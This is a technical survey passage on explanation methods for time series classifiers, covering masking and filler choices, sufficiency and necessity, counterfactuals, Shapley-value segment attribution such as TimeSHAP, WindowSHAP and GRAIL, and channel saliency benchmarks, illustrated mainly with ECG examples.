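Enguehard tested the masks on the hospital mortality network by replacing the highest-scoring 20 percent of cells with zeros, which should lower accuracy if the explanation is good. Accuracy fell to 0.943 with Extrmask and to 0.975 with Dynamask. A variant with no filler network, which used zeros, reached 0.951, so most of the gain came without a learned filler. Enguehard's explanation is that Dynamask filled gaps with the patient's own average, which reveals most of what the mask was supposed to hide because many measurements change little during a stay. A zero, by contrast, is the average over all patients, because the data were normalised. The test also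 favours a method that trains its fillers towards zero. When averages over time replaced the top cells instead, accuracy was 0.981 with Extrmask and 0.990 with Dynamask.

ContraLSP, from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, keeps the learned filler but trains it to look like a different kind of series. It sorts the fillers for a batch of series into two clusters by similarity, then pulls each filler towards the opposite cluster and away from its own. If a heartbeat still gets the label "hypertrophy" after its unimportant stretches have come to resemble those of unlike heartbeats, the model must be basing the label on the remaining stretches. However, the clustering doesn't use class labels, so the opposite cluster need not match the opposite diagnosis. ContraLSP also changes the mask by giving each cell a gate that random noise pushes open or shut during training, with a penalty on the number of open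 gates. A second network follows the trend of the series to keep the mask smooth.

TimeX (2023) trains a copy of the classifier on the unrealistic filled-in series, instead of making the series more realistic, and requires the copy to agree with the original. *TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) objects that this requires access to the original's architecture and weights, and that a copy which behaves like the original may work differently.

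They also describe a subtler failure, which they call signaling. For example, the mask might keep the first row of lead I whenever the label is "hypertrophy" and the last row whenever it is "normal". The copy could then learn to infer the label from which row is visible. The explanation would be tiny and perfectly predictive but would contain no information about the heart.

### The information bottleneck

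TimeX++ starts from a principle that has this same weakness. The information bottleneck defines the best explanation $X'$ of an input $X$ with output $Y$ as the solution of

$$\min_{X'} \; I(X; X') - \alpha\, I(X'; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Minimising the first term makes the explanation keep little of the recording, and maximising the second makes it retain whatever determines the output. The constant $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The one-row signal scores almost perfectly on both. Mutual information is also very hard to estimate for tables with thousands of numbers.

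TimeX++ replaces both terms. In place of $I(X'; Y)$, it runs the original classifier on a series built from the explanation and compares the output with the one for the full recording. A secret code fails this test because the classifier never learned it. In place of $I(X; X')$, it charges a cost for each cell's probability $\pi$ of staying visible:

$$\pi \log\frac{\pi}{r} + (1-\pi)\log\frac{1-\pi}{1-r}$$

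With $r = 0.1$, the penalty is 2.30 for keeping a cell for certain and 0.11 for dropping it, which favours small masks. With $r = 0.5$, the default that Zheng and colleagues use for attributions, the penalty is 0.69 either way. This setting penalises any firm decision about a cell without favouring small masks, so a cell is firmly kept or dropped only where the prediction depends on it.

A generator network produces the series that the classifier receives. One penalty keeps its output close to the distribution of real data, and another keeps it close to a simple reference, the masked series with noise in the gaps. The second penalty is crucial because the generator has access to the whole recording and could otherwise restore what the mask removed. Without this penalty, the score for locating the known informative cells on FreqShapes fell from 0.89 to 0.19.

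The 2026 framework of Zheng and colleagues, which reuses the name TimeX++, puts this into a single objective:

$$L\big(Y^{*}, f(\tilde{X})\big) + \alpha L_{\text{mask}} + \beta\,(L_{\text{distribution}} + L_{\text{bound}})$$

For an attribution, the target $Y^{*}$ is the model's own output. A counterfactual is a changed series that the model classifies differently, so its $Y^{*}$ is the other class, and the last term penalises changes outside the mask.

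They scored attributions by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means that the map ranks every informative cell above every other cell:

| Dataset and network explained | Integrated Gradients | TimeX | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes, transformer | 0.752 | 0.832 | 0.891 |
| FreqShapes, convolutional | 0.991 | 0.749 | 0.913 |
| SeqComb-MV (four channels), transformer | 0.330 | 0.688 | 0.759 |
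| SeqComb-MV (four channels), LSTM | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.405 |
| ECG, transformer | 0.418 | 0.472 | 0.660 |

TimeX++ leads in four of the five rows, but the network matters as much as the explainer. On FreqShapes with a convolutional network, plain Integrated Gradients is nearly perfect. With an LSTM on four channels, even the best method locates the informative cells poorly. TimeX++ takes 3 to 15 minutes to train for each data split, but it then explains a new series in one pass, far faster than Integrated Gradients.

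Real datasets rarely label which cells are informative, so Zheng and colleagues removed the 10 percent of cells that each explainer ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's performance fell. On brain recordings, the results for Dynamask, TimeX and TimeX++ were between 0.82 and 0.85 when averages replaced the removed cells, and between 0.36 and 0.45 when zeros did. The choice of filler affected the results more than the choice of explainer.

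### Enough to keep the prediction, or needed for it

In their standard forms, Dynamask, Extrmask and TimeX++ search for cells that are sufficient to preserve the prediction when everything else is removed. Occlusion instead searches for necessary cells, whose removal changes the prediction.

Part of a recording can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a network labels a recording "heart attack" if the ST segment is raised in lead II or lead III. When both are raised, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary, so occluding them one at a time gives both a score of zero. If the network instead requires a raised segment in both leads, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

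Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, give the two ideas exact definitions. Let $\hat{y}$ be the original prediction, $\hat{y}_{\text{keep}}$ the prediction after random filler replaces everything outside the mask $M$, and $\hat{y}_{\text{drop}}$ the prediction after filler replaces everything inside it. Then

$$\text{PS}(M) = P(\hat{y}_{\text{keep}} = \hat{y} \mid \hat{y}_{\text{drop}} \neq \hat{y}), \qquad \text{PN}(M) = P(\hat{y}_{\text{drop}} \neq \hat{y} \mid \hat{y}_{\text{keep}} = \hat{y})$$

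are the probabilities of sufficiency and of necessity, over random draws of the filler. The filler problem therefore remains inside the definitions.

Their motivating example is a heart attack that raises the ST segment in some leads and lowers it in the opposite ones. They write that the lowered segment can preserve the prediction by itself, but that only masking the raised one flips it. Both can hardly be true of one network, because if the lowered segment is enough alone, the prediction should usually survive masking the raised one, unless something else in the recording then counts against the diagnosis. Still, they are right that when pieces of evidence tend to occur together, a mask can look adequate even though the network barely uses the cells it highlights.

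Ma and colleagues' method, TimePNS, has two stages:

1. It trains a mask that preserves the prediction, along with a model of the series as a mixture of hidden factors that influence each other over time.
2. It changes one hidden factor at one moment, carries the consequences forward through the learned influences, converts the result back into a series and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. These drops train a gate that refines the mask.

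Changing hidden factors avoids leaving gaps in the signal, because a change to one factor also adjusts the later values that depend on it. The results depend on how well the learned factors describe the data, and the repeated interventions take a lot of computation.

In one example from an epilepsy dataset, Ma and colleagues took the half of the time steps that each method ranked highest. Each method's selection was sufficient to preserve the prediction on its own. Removing the steps that TimeX selected lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001, compared with 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. They also compared the steps on which the methods disagreed. The steps that only TimePNS selected changed the output more in five of six comparisons.

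TimePNS's lead in locating known informative cells is less secure. On SeqComb-MV, Ma and colleagues report 0.746 for TimePNS and 0.666 for TimeX++, but Zheng and colleagues report 0.759 for TimeX++, their own method. Both teams report 0.688 for TimeX, so the disagreement concerns TimeX++. On the other two synthetic datasets that both teams used, TimePNS also beats TimeX++ by Ma and colleagues' figures but falls below the TimeX++ scores that Zheng and colleagues report.

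Searching directly for necessary evidence is difficult. A deletion mask does this by covering as few cells as possible while changing the model's output as much as possible. Enguehard tried this with Extrmask, defining the largest change as a shift to the model's output for a series of zeros. Recall rose from 0.78 to 0.86, but precision fell from 0.89 to 0.35.

### Borrowing a stretch from another class

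A deletion mask shows which parts of a series affect the prediction most when removed, but not how those parts would have to change for the model to give another label. A counterfactual series shows this because it resembles the input but gets a different label from the model. A cardiologist can use one to see which change to a heartbeat would have turned the prediction from "normal" to "heart attack".

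*Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) introduces Native Guide, a method that builds counterfactuals from real data. It finds the nearest unlike neighbour, the training series closest to the input among those with a different label. It then uses a map of the classifier's weights to find the neighbour's most influential stretch, and copies that stretch into the same position in the input. If the prediction doesn't flip, the method lengthens the stretch and tries again. In the worst case it copies the whole neighbour.

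Plain splicing can produce an unrealistic series even when the neighbour is realistic. In a heartbeat recording, for example, if the neighbour's QRS complex comes 60 milliseconds later than the patient's, copying a stretch from the same time steps can produce a beat with two half-complexes.

Later methods have other ways of choosing which stretch of the series to change. Some paste in a shapelet, a short pattern whose presence helps distinguish the classes. Motif-guided methods find one representative pattern for each class in advance and insert the target class's pattern, so they don't have to search for a new one for each input. Saliency-guided methods learn a map of influential cells at the same time as they learn how to change them.

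A useful counterfactual has to pass three tests. It must be valid, meaning that the model does assign the new label. The change should be small, in the number of cells and in how far they move. And the result should be plausible as a recording. Delaney and colleagues found that the second and third tests can conflict. They compared Native Guide with a standard optimiser, which searches for the closest input that gets the other label by minimising

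$$\lambda\,(f(x') - c')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $c'$ is the desired output and $d$ the distance from the original. The optimiser's series were closer to the inputs than real neighbours were, both in total and in squared change. Their largest single change, however, was bigger, because many contained erratic spikes. On the ECG data, one outlier detector flagged 50 percent of the optimiser's series as out of distribution and 16 percent of Native Guide's. A second gave 22 and 2 percent, and a third barely separated the two, with 28 and 26.

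### When the change is only noise

Optimisers find such series because small changes to many cells of a long input can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose changing any one of the heartbeat's 1,200 cells moves the hypertrophy score by 0.1 points per millivolt on average, upwards for some cells and downwards for others. Moving every cell by 0.02 millivolts in the direction that lowers the score then reduces it by about $1{,}200 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 = 2.4$ points, from 2.0 to −0.4. On standard ECG paper, 0.02 millivolts is a fifth of a millimetre. The new series is valid, but so close to the original that no cardiologist could tell the two apart.

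This is an adversarial example, an input with a tiny change designed to fool the model. It is faithful to how the model responds, and it could show an engineer how fragile the classifier is. But it is useless as an explanation of the diagnosis, because the ripple doesn't correspond to any difference between a thickened heart and a normal one.

Zheng and colleagues try to prevent this by letting the counterfactual change only the cells inside the attribution mask. They compared it with four earlier methods. CoMTE swaps in whole channels from a series of the other class, AB-CF swaps segments, CONFETTI searches for short stretches, and M-CELS follows a learned saliency map. On single-channel ECGs the results were:

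| Method | Share that reach the target class | Average confidence in that class | Share of cells changed | Average change per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 1.000 | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.275 |
| AB-CF | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.701 | 0.189 |
| CONFETTI | 0.977 | 0.505 | 0.287 | 0.080 |
| M-CELS | 0.231 | 0.242 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.084 | 0.251 |

M-CELS makes the smallest changes but usually fails to flip the label. CONFETTI flips it, but its counterfactuals land just past the decision boundary, so a little noise can flip the label back. When Zheng and colleagues added random noise to half of the time steps on two synthetic datasets, TimeX++ counterfactuals kept their new label more than 80 percent of the time, while the share of CONFETTI counterfactuals that did so dropped sharply.

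TimeX++ changes only 8 percent of the cells, yet averaged over the whole series, its changes are nearly as large per cell as those from CoMTE's complete replacement. Each altered cell moves by about 3.0 on average, some eleven times as far as with CoMTE. A reader can at least see these large changes in a few places, whereas CoMTE's small changes are spread across the recording. It is unclear whether a heart could produce the altered recording, and Zheng and colleagues measured the distance from real data only for their attribution series.

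## Dividing credit among time segments

If a raised ST segment in either of two leads is enough for a network to diagnose a heart attack, occluding one lead at a time gives both leads a score of zero. The Shapley value avoids this by measuring what each part of the input adds to every combination of the other parts. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation, the players are parts of the input and the winnings are the model's output.

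### A game with two segments

Suppose the players are two segments of a heartbeat, the QRS complex (A) and the T wave (B), and a classifier's score for hypertrophy depends on which of them the recording contains:

| Segments present | Model score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The segments can join in two orders. If A joins first, it adds 0.4 and B then adds another 0.4. If B joins first, it adds 0.2 and A then adds 0.6. Averaging over both orders gives A 0.5 and B 0.3. Shapley values satisfy completeness, so these sum to 0.8, the difference between the scores with both segments and with neither. Alone, A adds 0.4 and B adds 0.2. The other 0.2 arises only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally.

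For a set $P$ of $n$ players, the value of player $p$ is

$$\phi_p = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{p\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{p\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a coalition, meaning a group of players already present, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those players are present. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $p$.

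In the heart attack example, whichever raised lead joins first produces the diagnosis and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. Each lead also gets half if the network needs both, because the one that joins last makes the difference. Shapley values alone therefore don't show whether two pieces of evidence can replace each other or only work together.

### Why single time steps make poor players

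Neighbouring time steps carry almost the same information. Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues point out in *WindowSHAP* that the credit for an important stretch of the series is therefore spread over many small scores, which are hard to read. A segment gets one score, for a shape that a cardiologist may be able to name. Nayebi and colleagues also see it as an advantage that opposite scores of neighbouring steps cancel within a segment, because they take this as a sign that the stretch does not matter. But cancelling shows only that the stretch has little net effect, since a spike's upstroke and downstroke can each affect the prediction and still have scores that cancel.

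Using segments also reduces computation. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ players, which is about a million runs for 20 players. The 60 windows that cover the three-lead heartbeat give about $10^{18}$ coalitions, which would take more than 36,000 years at a million runs per second. Using all 1,200 cells as players would give about $10^{361}$ coalitions.

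Most methods therefore estimate the values from a sample. Permutation sampling draws random orders, adds the players one by one and averages how much each changes the output. KernelSHAP, the most common estimator, runs the model on random coalitions and fits a linear model with one coefficient per player. It weights the coalitions so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. Nearly empty and nearly full coalitions get the most weight, because they show the effect of a single player most clearly. With ten players, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. LIME, an older method, fits a similar linear model with different weights, and its coefficients need not add up to the change in output.

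### Merging time steps into fewer players

In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) reduced the number of players by merging old events. Their recurrent network reads the logins, transactions and settings changes on a bank account and estimates whether a thief has taken it over. The median history had about 139 events, so the 32,000 coalitions they ran for each explanation were a tiny fraction of the $2^{139}$ possible.

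TimeSHAP splits each history into an older and a newer part and treats them as the only two players, so each split requires four coalitions. The newer part starts with only the latest event and grows backward one event at a time until the older part's Shapley value falls below a tolerance. TimeSHAP then merges the older part into one player. With a tolerance of 0.025, this reduced the median history to 14 players and raised the share of histories short enough for exact Shapley values from 10 to 58 percent.

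In one history of 286 events, the model's fraud score was 0.84. The current transaction contributed 0.001 of that, while a change to the account four events earlier contributed 0.48. An explainer that perturbed only the current event would have missed the account change's contribution.

TimeSHAP tests its assumption that early events are unimportant. Nayebi and colleagues object that this assumption is wrong for an anomaly near the start of a series, but if an early event matters, the cut moves back past it and few events merge. A more serious risk is that positive and negative contributions among the old events cancel, which can bring their total below the tolerance too soon.

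WindowSHAP merges neighbouring steps anywhere in the series, in one of three ways:

- The stationary version uses windows of equal length.
- The sliding version compares the inside of one window with everything outside it, moves the window along, and averages the scores where windows overlap.
- The dynamic version starts with one window per channel, halves every window whose value exceeds a threshold, and repeats until none does or the number of windows reaches a limit.

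On hospital records with 62 variables and 120 hourly steps, KernelSHAP needed 104 seconds and about 90 gigabytes of memory to score each variable at each hour. WindowSHAP, which scores windows of time instead, cut the computing time by 80 percent with ten-hour windows. In tests on 50 records from each of three clinical datasets, its explanations were usually as good as or better than those of KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP, though KernelSHAP was slightly ahead on one of the two measures for intensive-care data.

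The dynamic version needs one threshold that suits every patient, even though the values add up to a different total for each one. It can also fail to split a window whose halves push the output in opposite directions, because their effects can cancel and leave the window with a score near zero.

If the reader only needs one score per sensor, each sensor's whole history can be treated as a single player. *ShaTS* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in industrial plants, reports that this stays fast enough for live monitoring as the input window grows, while scoring individual cells and adding up the scores soon exceeded a one-second limit.

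### Where to put the boundaries

Windows of equal length don't follow the shape of the signal, so they can split a pattern. A QRS complex of 45 rows overlaps at least three windows of 20 rows, so the credit for it is divided among them. Other methods try to place boundaries where they don't cut through patterns.

In *TS-MULE*, Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021) adapted LIME to forecasting and compared several ways of cutting a series into segments. One computes the distance from each short window to the most similar window elsewhere in the series, and cuts where this distance changes sharply. Another sorts the values into levels such as low, middle and high, and cuts wherever the level changes. In their preliminary results, equal windows worked well for air-quality forecasts from 24 time steps, while cuts based on window similarity did better for traffic forecasts from 72. They suggest that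 shapelets could also supply segments.

*LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) adapts LIME to time series classification. It finds each window's closest match in the series and places a boundary where adjacent windows have different matches. A heartbeat that resembles the others therefore tends to stay separate from an unusual stretch next to it. The method also perturbs segments in a way meant to keep the series realistic. Sivill and Flach report that it outperformed earlier versions of LIME for time series on a variety of tasks.

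It is less clear that careful boundaries improve the scores. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared equal windows with seven other segmentation methods, including the one from LIMESegment, on five datasets and four classifiers. Equal windows usually did at least as well as the others and took almost no computation. Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method, but the experiments they describe vary the method, the filler and the dataset rather than the number.

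The main exception was a set of light curves from stars, on which three methods produced very uneven segments. Those three did worse than the rest when the test replaced important points with random noise and the explainer used zeros as its baseline. They did better when the test replaced the points with the overall mean, so this experiment does not show which boundaries are better.

When segments are uneven, the way scores are drawn on a map also affects which segment looks more important. Suppose a QRS complex of 45 rows scores 0.9 and a flat stretch of 100 rows scores 1.0. If every row shows its segment's full score, the flat stretch looks more important. Dividing each score by its segment's length gives 0.02 per row for the complex and 0.01 for the flat stretch, and it preserves completeness. WindowSHAP already divided scores this way, and Papadeas and colleagues found that doing so improved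 test results in most cases where segments were uneven.

Change points depend only on the signal, so they can miss a boundary that matters to the model. Menadjiev and colleagues developed GRAIL, an explanation method that trains a network to select the regions a classifier relies on. They compared these regions with change-point segments by checking how well each region's score predicted the change in output when that region was replaced. The learned regions did better on three of four datasets (0.73 against 0.68 on LUDB, for example), and the change-point segments did better on the fourth (0.56 against 0.52).

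The learned boundaries worked on LUDB only after a correction. The network often placed them in the middle of a wave, and moving each one to the nearest clean break raised the result from 0.34 to 0.73. Boundaries marked by cardiologists beat both automatic methods, so they are the better choice where they exist.

### Grouping channels as well as time steps

All these methods can still scatter the credit for a pattern that several channels share. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) treats each group of related channels over a stretch of time as one player.

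The method first measures how strongly the channels in each pair depend on each other across the training data, including non-linear dependence, and clusters the channels accordingly. For twelve-lead ECGs, the resulting groups included V2 with V3 and V4 with V5, while V1 stayed on its own. These groups show statistical dependence, not causation.

The method then cuts each group's timeline separately. It tries every allowed cut and computes how much the distribution of values differs between the two sides. If the largest difference exceeds what random reshuffling of the time steps would usually produce, the method cuts there and repeats the search within both parts. Finally, it estimates the Shapley values by permutation sampling, replacing the values of absent players with each channel's mean.

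Grouping the 12,000 cells of a ten-second ECG into about 32 players makes the explanation manageable. But Kim and Park set the shortest allowed segment for these ECGs to one second, which is longer than a typical heartbeat, so no player can isolate a QRS complex. The scores can only show which second or seconds mattered in which leads.

In deletion tests, GroupSegment-SHAP did better than five other Shapley methods on all four datasets. An ablation on electricity-transformer data separated the effects of grouping and cutting. Higher scores mean that removing the top-ranked cells did more damage to the forecast:

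| Channels | Time cuts | Deletion score | Average number of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | Where the distribution shifts | 25.9 | 24 |
| Grouped | Equal windows | 23.3 | 24 |
| Separate | Equal windows | 20.8 | 41 |
| Separate | Where the distribution shifts | 18.2 | 41 |

Grouping the channels helped with both ways of cutting the series into segments. Cutting at distribution shifts helped only when the channels were grouped, which fits the finding that elaborate segment boundaries often help only a little.

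On synthetic data, the regions highlighted by Kim and Park's method overlapped the true ones 24 percent more than those of the next best method. Kim and Park caution that they built each true pattern as a block covering a group of channels over a time segment, which may favour their method. Menadjiev and colleagues reimplemented the method and found it weaker than window-based methods on heartbeat data, but that data had only one channel, so there were no channels to group.

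### GRAIL: named regions and realistic replacements

The methods described so far mostly replace players that are absent from a coalition with zeros, means or other fixed values. GRAIL instead replaces an absent region with a newly generated one that could plausibly belong to a real recording, and uses these replacements to compute Shapley-type scores for named regions and their features. *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation* had already proposed a generative model to generate such replacements, together with a greedy search for the smallest set of critical segments.

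It evaluates a coalition as follows:

1. Divide the beat into named regions, such as the P wave, the QRS complex, the T wave and the quiet stretches between them.
2. Describe each region by a few features. The default set contains its average level, its slope, its roughness, and the height and position of its peak. A version for ECGs uses clinical measures such as the width of the QRS complex.
3. Keep the observed values of the features that are present, and draw values for the absent ones from a reference set, by default recordings with a normal label.
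4. Generate each region from these feature values with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. The process also takes account of the samples just outside the region, so that the new curve joins up with its neighbours.
5. Run the classifier on the resulting beat and average its output over several random draws.

In symbols, the value of a coalition is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[f(x'(S,\omega))\big]$$

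where $x'(S,\omega)$ is the generated beat and $\omega$ stands for the random draws. With the QRS complex absent, the classifier receives a beat with an ordinary QRS complex instead of a flat line. The score of the patient's own complex then measures how its departure from normal affects the output. A reference set with a different diagnosis would answer a different question. On real heartbeats, five choices of reference gave nearly the same faithfulness (0.67 to 0.70), so such tests do not show which to choose, and a reader has to know which one the explanation uses.

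### Owen values: features inside regions

The players in GRAIL are features grouped into regions. Owen values, a two-level version of Shapley values, account for this grouping by averaging only over orders in which the features of each region join consecutively.

Take the example from the start of this section and split segment A, the QRS complex, into its height and its width. Suppose the model scores 0.4 with the height alone, 0.2 with the width alone, 0.8 with the height and the T wave, and 0.4 with the width and the T wave. The other scores stay the same. Of the six possible orders, four keep height and width together:

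| Order of joining | Height adds | Width adds | T wave adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height, width, T wave | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Width, height, T wave | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| T wave, height, width | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| T wave, width, height | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Height and width together get 0.5, which is the Shapley value of the whole QRS complex in the two-segment game. A cardiologist can therefore read the explanation by region and then by feature, and the totals will agree. GRAIL samples 128 such orders by default. It keeps the random draws fixed within each order, so that each step measures the effect of one feature rather than random differences between curves.

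A handful of features cannot reproduce every detail of a real QRS complex. Even with all features present, the classifier's output for the generated beat differs from its output for the original. This difference is the residual:

$$\rho = f(x) - v(N)$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. A large residual means that the features miss something the model uses. GRAIL can also give each region one more player, which restores the exact remaining shape when it is present. This reduces the residual to zero and makes the scores complete, but the credit for the missing detail then goes to a player that has no clinical name. On engine-sensor data, only 18 percent of the credit went to named features with the default generator, against about half with a generator that draws rougher curves.

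In a test on 40 premature beats, which typically have an abnormal QRS complex, that complex received the most credit on 31. The quiet stretches ranked second, with an average total of 3.42 against 5.07 for the QRS complex. Their total combines six stretches, none of which averaged more than 0.89, so merging many minor segments can make them look like a major one.

### How much the patient's age counted

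Some ECG classifiers also receive facts about the patient, such as age and sex. GRAIL can treat each fact as a separate player, so its credit is on the same scale as the waveform's. That scale is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the diagnosis to the probability of its absence.

Menadjiev and colleagues applied this to a classifier that detects hypertrophy in LUDB recordings. Over 40 cases, the scores had these average sizes, ignoring their signs:

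| Player | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|
| Age | 1.663 |
| Top ECG region | 1.542 |
| QRS complex | 1.430 |
| Sex | 0.238 |

A change of 1.663 in log-odds multiplies or divides the odds by about 5.3. The gap between age and the top ECG region is small for a sample of 40 cases, but age also ranked highest among the players in 62.5 percent of them. As a separate check, the researchers set only age to a typical value, which moved the log-odds by 1.149 on average. In synthetic data with known roles, the method gave high scores to the patient facts that mattered and a score near zero to an irrelevant one.

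The result shows that the classifier relies heavily on age, but not whether it should. Some reliance is reasonable, because cardiologists also consider age when they read QRS voltages. But a classifier that mostly guesses from age would be of little use to an older patient with a healthy heart. Explanations can prompt people to check such reliance. When TimeSHAP gave high scores to the age of bank customers, Bento and colleagues audited the fraud detector and found that it raised more false alarms for older customers.

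### Limits of GRAIL

The generator's uncertainty estimates are miscalibrated, meaning that how often real regions fall within its predicted ranges differs from how often it predicts they will. Menadjiev and colleagues measured the mismatch with a statistic that is zero for perfect agreement and got 0.23 to 0.40. They conclude that the generator's average curves are good enough for scoring but that its error bars are unreliable. The miscalibration may affect the scores, because each coalition's value is an average over the generator's random draws. The tests in which GRAIL does best use the same kind of generator to remove evidence, and GRAIL's lead disappears on some datasets when the tests remove evidence differently.

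The method is also slow. Menadjiev and colleagues report 17.9 seconds per ECG beat in one place and a median of 12.55 seconds in another. Adding leads makes it much slower, but it also let GRAIL identify the lead that cardiologists would expect to matter most. A network trained to predict the scores directly takes about 35 milliseconds per beat. Its faithfulness on real ECG beats was 0.78, close to the full method's 0.83, but on synthetic data it was 0.56, compared with the full method's 0.87.

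GRAIL works best when someone has already marked the regions. With automatic boundaries, its faithfulness on ECG beats fell from 0.83 to 0.50, and the generator fitted the data much worse. Nobody has yet tested whether cardiologists find GRAIL's explanations useful, and Menadjiev and colleagues plan a user study next.

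## Finding which sensor channels matter

A saliency map can highlight the right time segment without showing which sensors the network used. Suppose a network diagnoses hypertrophy from the QRS complex in lead V1 alone. If the map highlights those 45 rows in all three leads, a cardiologist can't tell from it that leads I and II contributed nothing. Identifying the channels that matter is useful because every extra sensor costs money, can break, and takes time to attach to a patient or a machine.

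### Seventy datasets with known answers

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* showed in 2020 how common this error is. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues generated series of 50 channels by 50 time steps. They drew each channel independently from one of seven random processes, such as plain noise, a noisy sine wave or a series in which each value depends on the one before. In most datasets, they added 1 to a chosen set of informative cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other.

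Combining ten layouts of the informative cells with seven processes gave 70 datasets. The informative cells formed a box that covered more than 35 percent of the table in some layouts and less than 10 percent in others. The box either stayed in the middle or moved from one series to the next. "Rare time" layouts put the signal in most channels for a few steps, and "rare feature" layouts put it in a few channels for most steps. In two layouts, the class depended on the box's position instead of its sign.

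The team trained an LSTM, an LSTM variant that attends to earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. They applied ten saliency methods to each model: six that use gradients, three that replace or shuffle inputs, and one that samples Shapley values. A random ranking served as the control.

The usual test deletes a fixed number of top-ranked cells and measures the loss of accuracy. But attributions fell off exponentially with rank, so two neighbouring cells in the ranking could have very different scores, and the deletions themselves put the series out of distribution. The benchmark handles both problems:

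1. Rank the cells by attribution.
2. Take cells from the top until they hold a chosen percentage of the total attribution.
3. Replace them with new draws from the random process that generated the data, which only works because the data are synthetic.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy, and repeat for every percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

The choice of network had the largest effect on how well a saliency map matched the informative cells, and the ten saliency methods did not clearly differ. On the LSTM, deleting the cells that a method ranked highest reduced accuracy about as fast as deleting random cells. The methods with the steepest accuracy drops usually had the lowest precision and recall.

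Ismail, Gunady and colleagues also computed precision and recall separately for time steps and for channels. The methods did better on time steps. On channels, recall was very high and precision very low, as happens when a map highlights everything. For example, if 5 of 50 channels matter at some step and the map marks all 50, recall is 1 and precision is 0.1.

The same data became easier to explain when arranged differently. A convolutional image network that processed the table as a picture produced saliency maps that separated the channels. Handwritten digits unrolled into a single channel of 784 steps also gave clear maps, but the maps were harder to read even with only two channels of 392 steps.

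Some of the reason is probably in the networks' first layer. If that layer computes $h_t = W x_t$ from all the channels at step $t$, the gradient for channel $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,c}} = \sum_k W_{k,c}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{t,k}}$$

The gradients of all channels at step $t$ share the factors $\partial f/\partial h_{t,k}$. When these are large, a channel that holds only noise at that step can still get a large gradient, unless its weights are small. This can't be the full explanation, because methods that only replace values also failed, and the benchmark does not establish the exact mechanism.

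### Scoring the moment first, then the channel

The benchmark's remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, starts from the part that the maps get right. It works on top of any saliency method:

1. Compute the map for the original series.
2. Set all channels at one time step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over all its cells. This is the step's time score. Repeat for every step.
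3. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one channel at that step to zero and add up the changes in the map in the same way. This is the channel score. Repeat for each channel.
4. Multiply the two scores. Cells at steps below the threshold get zero.

Here is how this works for two leads, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Time step | Time score | Lead | Channel score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
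| Peak of the QRS complex | 0.8 | V1 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Peak of the QRS complex | 0.8 | I | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Quiet stretch before the P wave | 0.2 | V1 | not computed | 0 |
| Quiet stretch before the P wave | 0.2 | I | not computed | 0 |

An ordinary map might have given both leads a high score at the peak. After rescaling, V1's score is nine times lead I's. But both factors are sums of absolute changes in the map, so the final scores have no sign and do not satisfy completeness.

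For a table of 50 time steps by 50 channels, the procedure needs 50 maps for the time scores and, if a tenth of the steps pass the threshold, 250 for the channel scores. With Integrated Gradients at 50 points per map, one explanation takes 15,000 gradient computations. A variant that scores each channel once over the whole series needs only 100 maps, but it ranks the channels in the same order at every step, so it can't show the evidence moving from one sensor to another.

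On the temporal convolutional network, rescaling raised the area under the precision-recall curve for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 when the box stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. A perfect map would score 1. Rescaling did not help SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, probably because the noise also disturbs the comparison between maps.

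### What held up in later tests

*XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023) found the same problem but mixed results for rescaling. It tested explainers on a convolutional network and an LSTM, using 60 single-channel and 60 multivariate datasets built by the same recipe. Every explainer located the informative cells less well when there were several channels. Rescaled maps were slightly simpler than the originals, with fewer highlighted cells, but the unscaled methods were slightly better at putting informative cells at the top of the ranking. Rescaling increased the share of total attribution that fell on informative cells for some methods and reduced it for others.

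Researchers still use it. *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025) combines it with Integrated Gradients to find the key image features and key moments for modeling lung ventilation from a sequence of CT scans.

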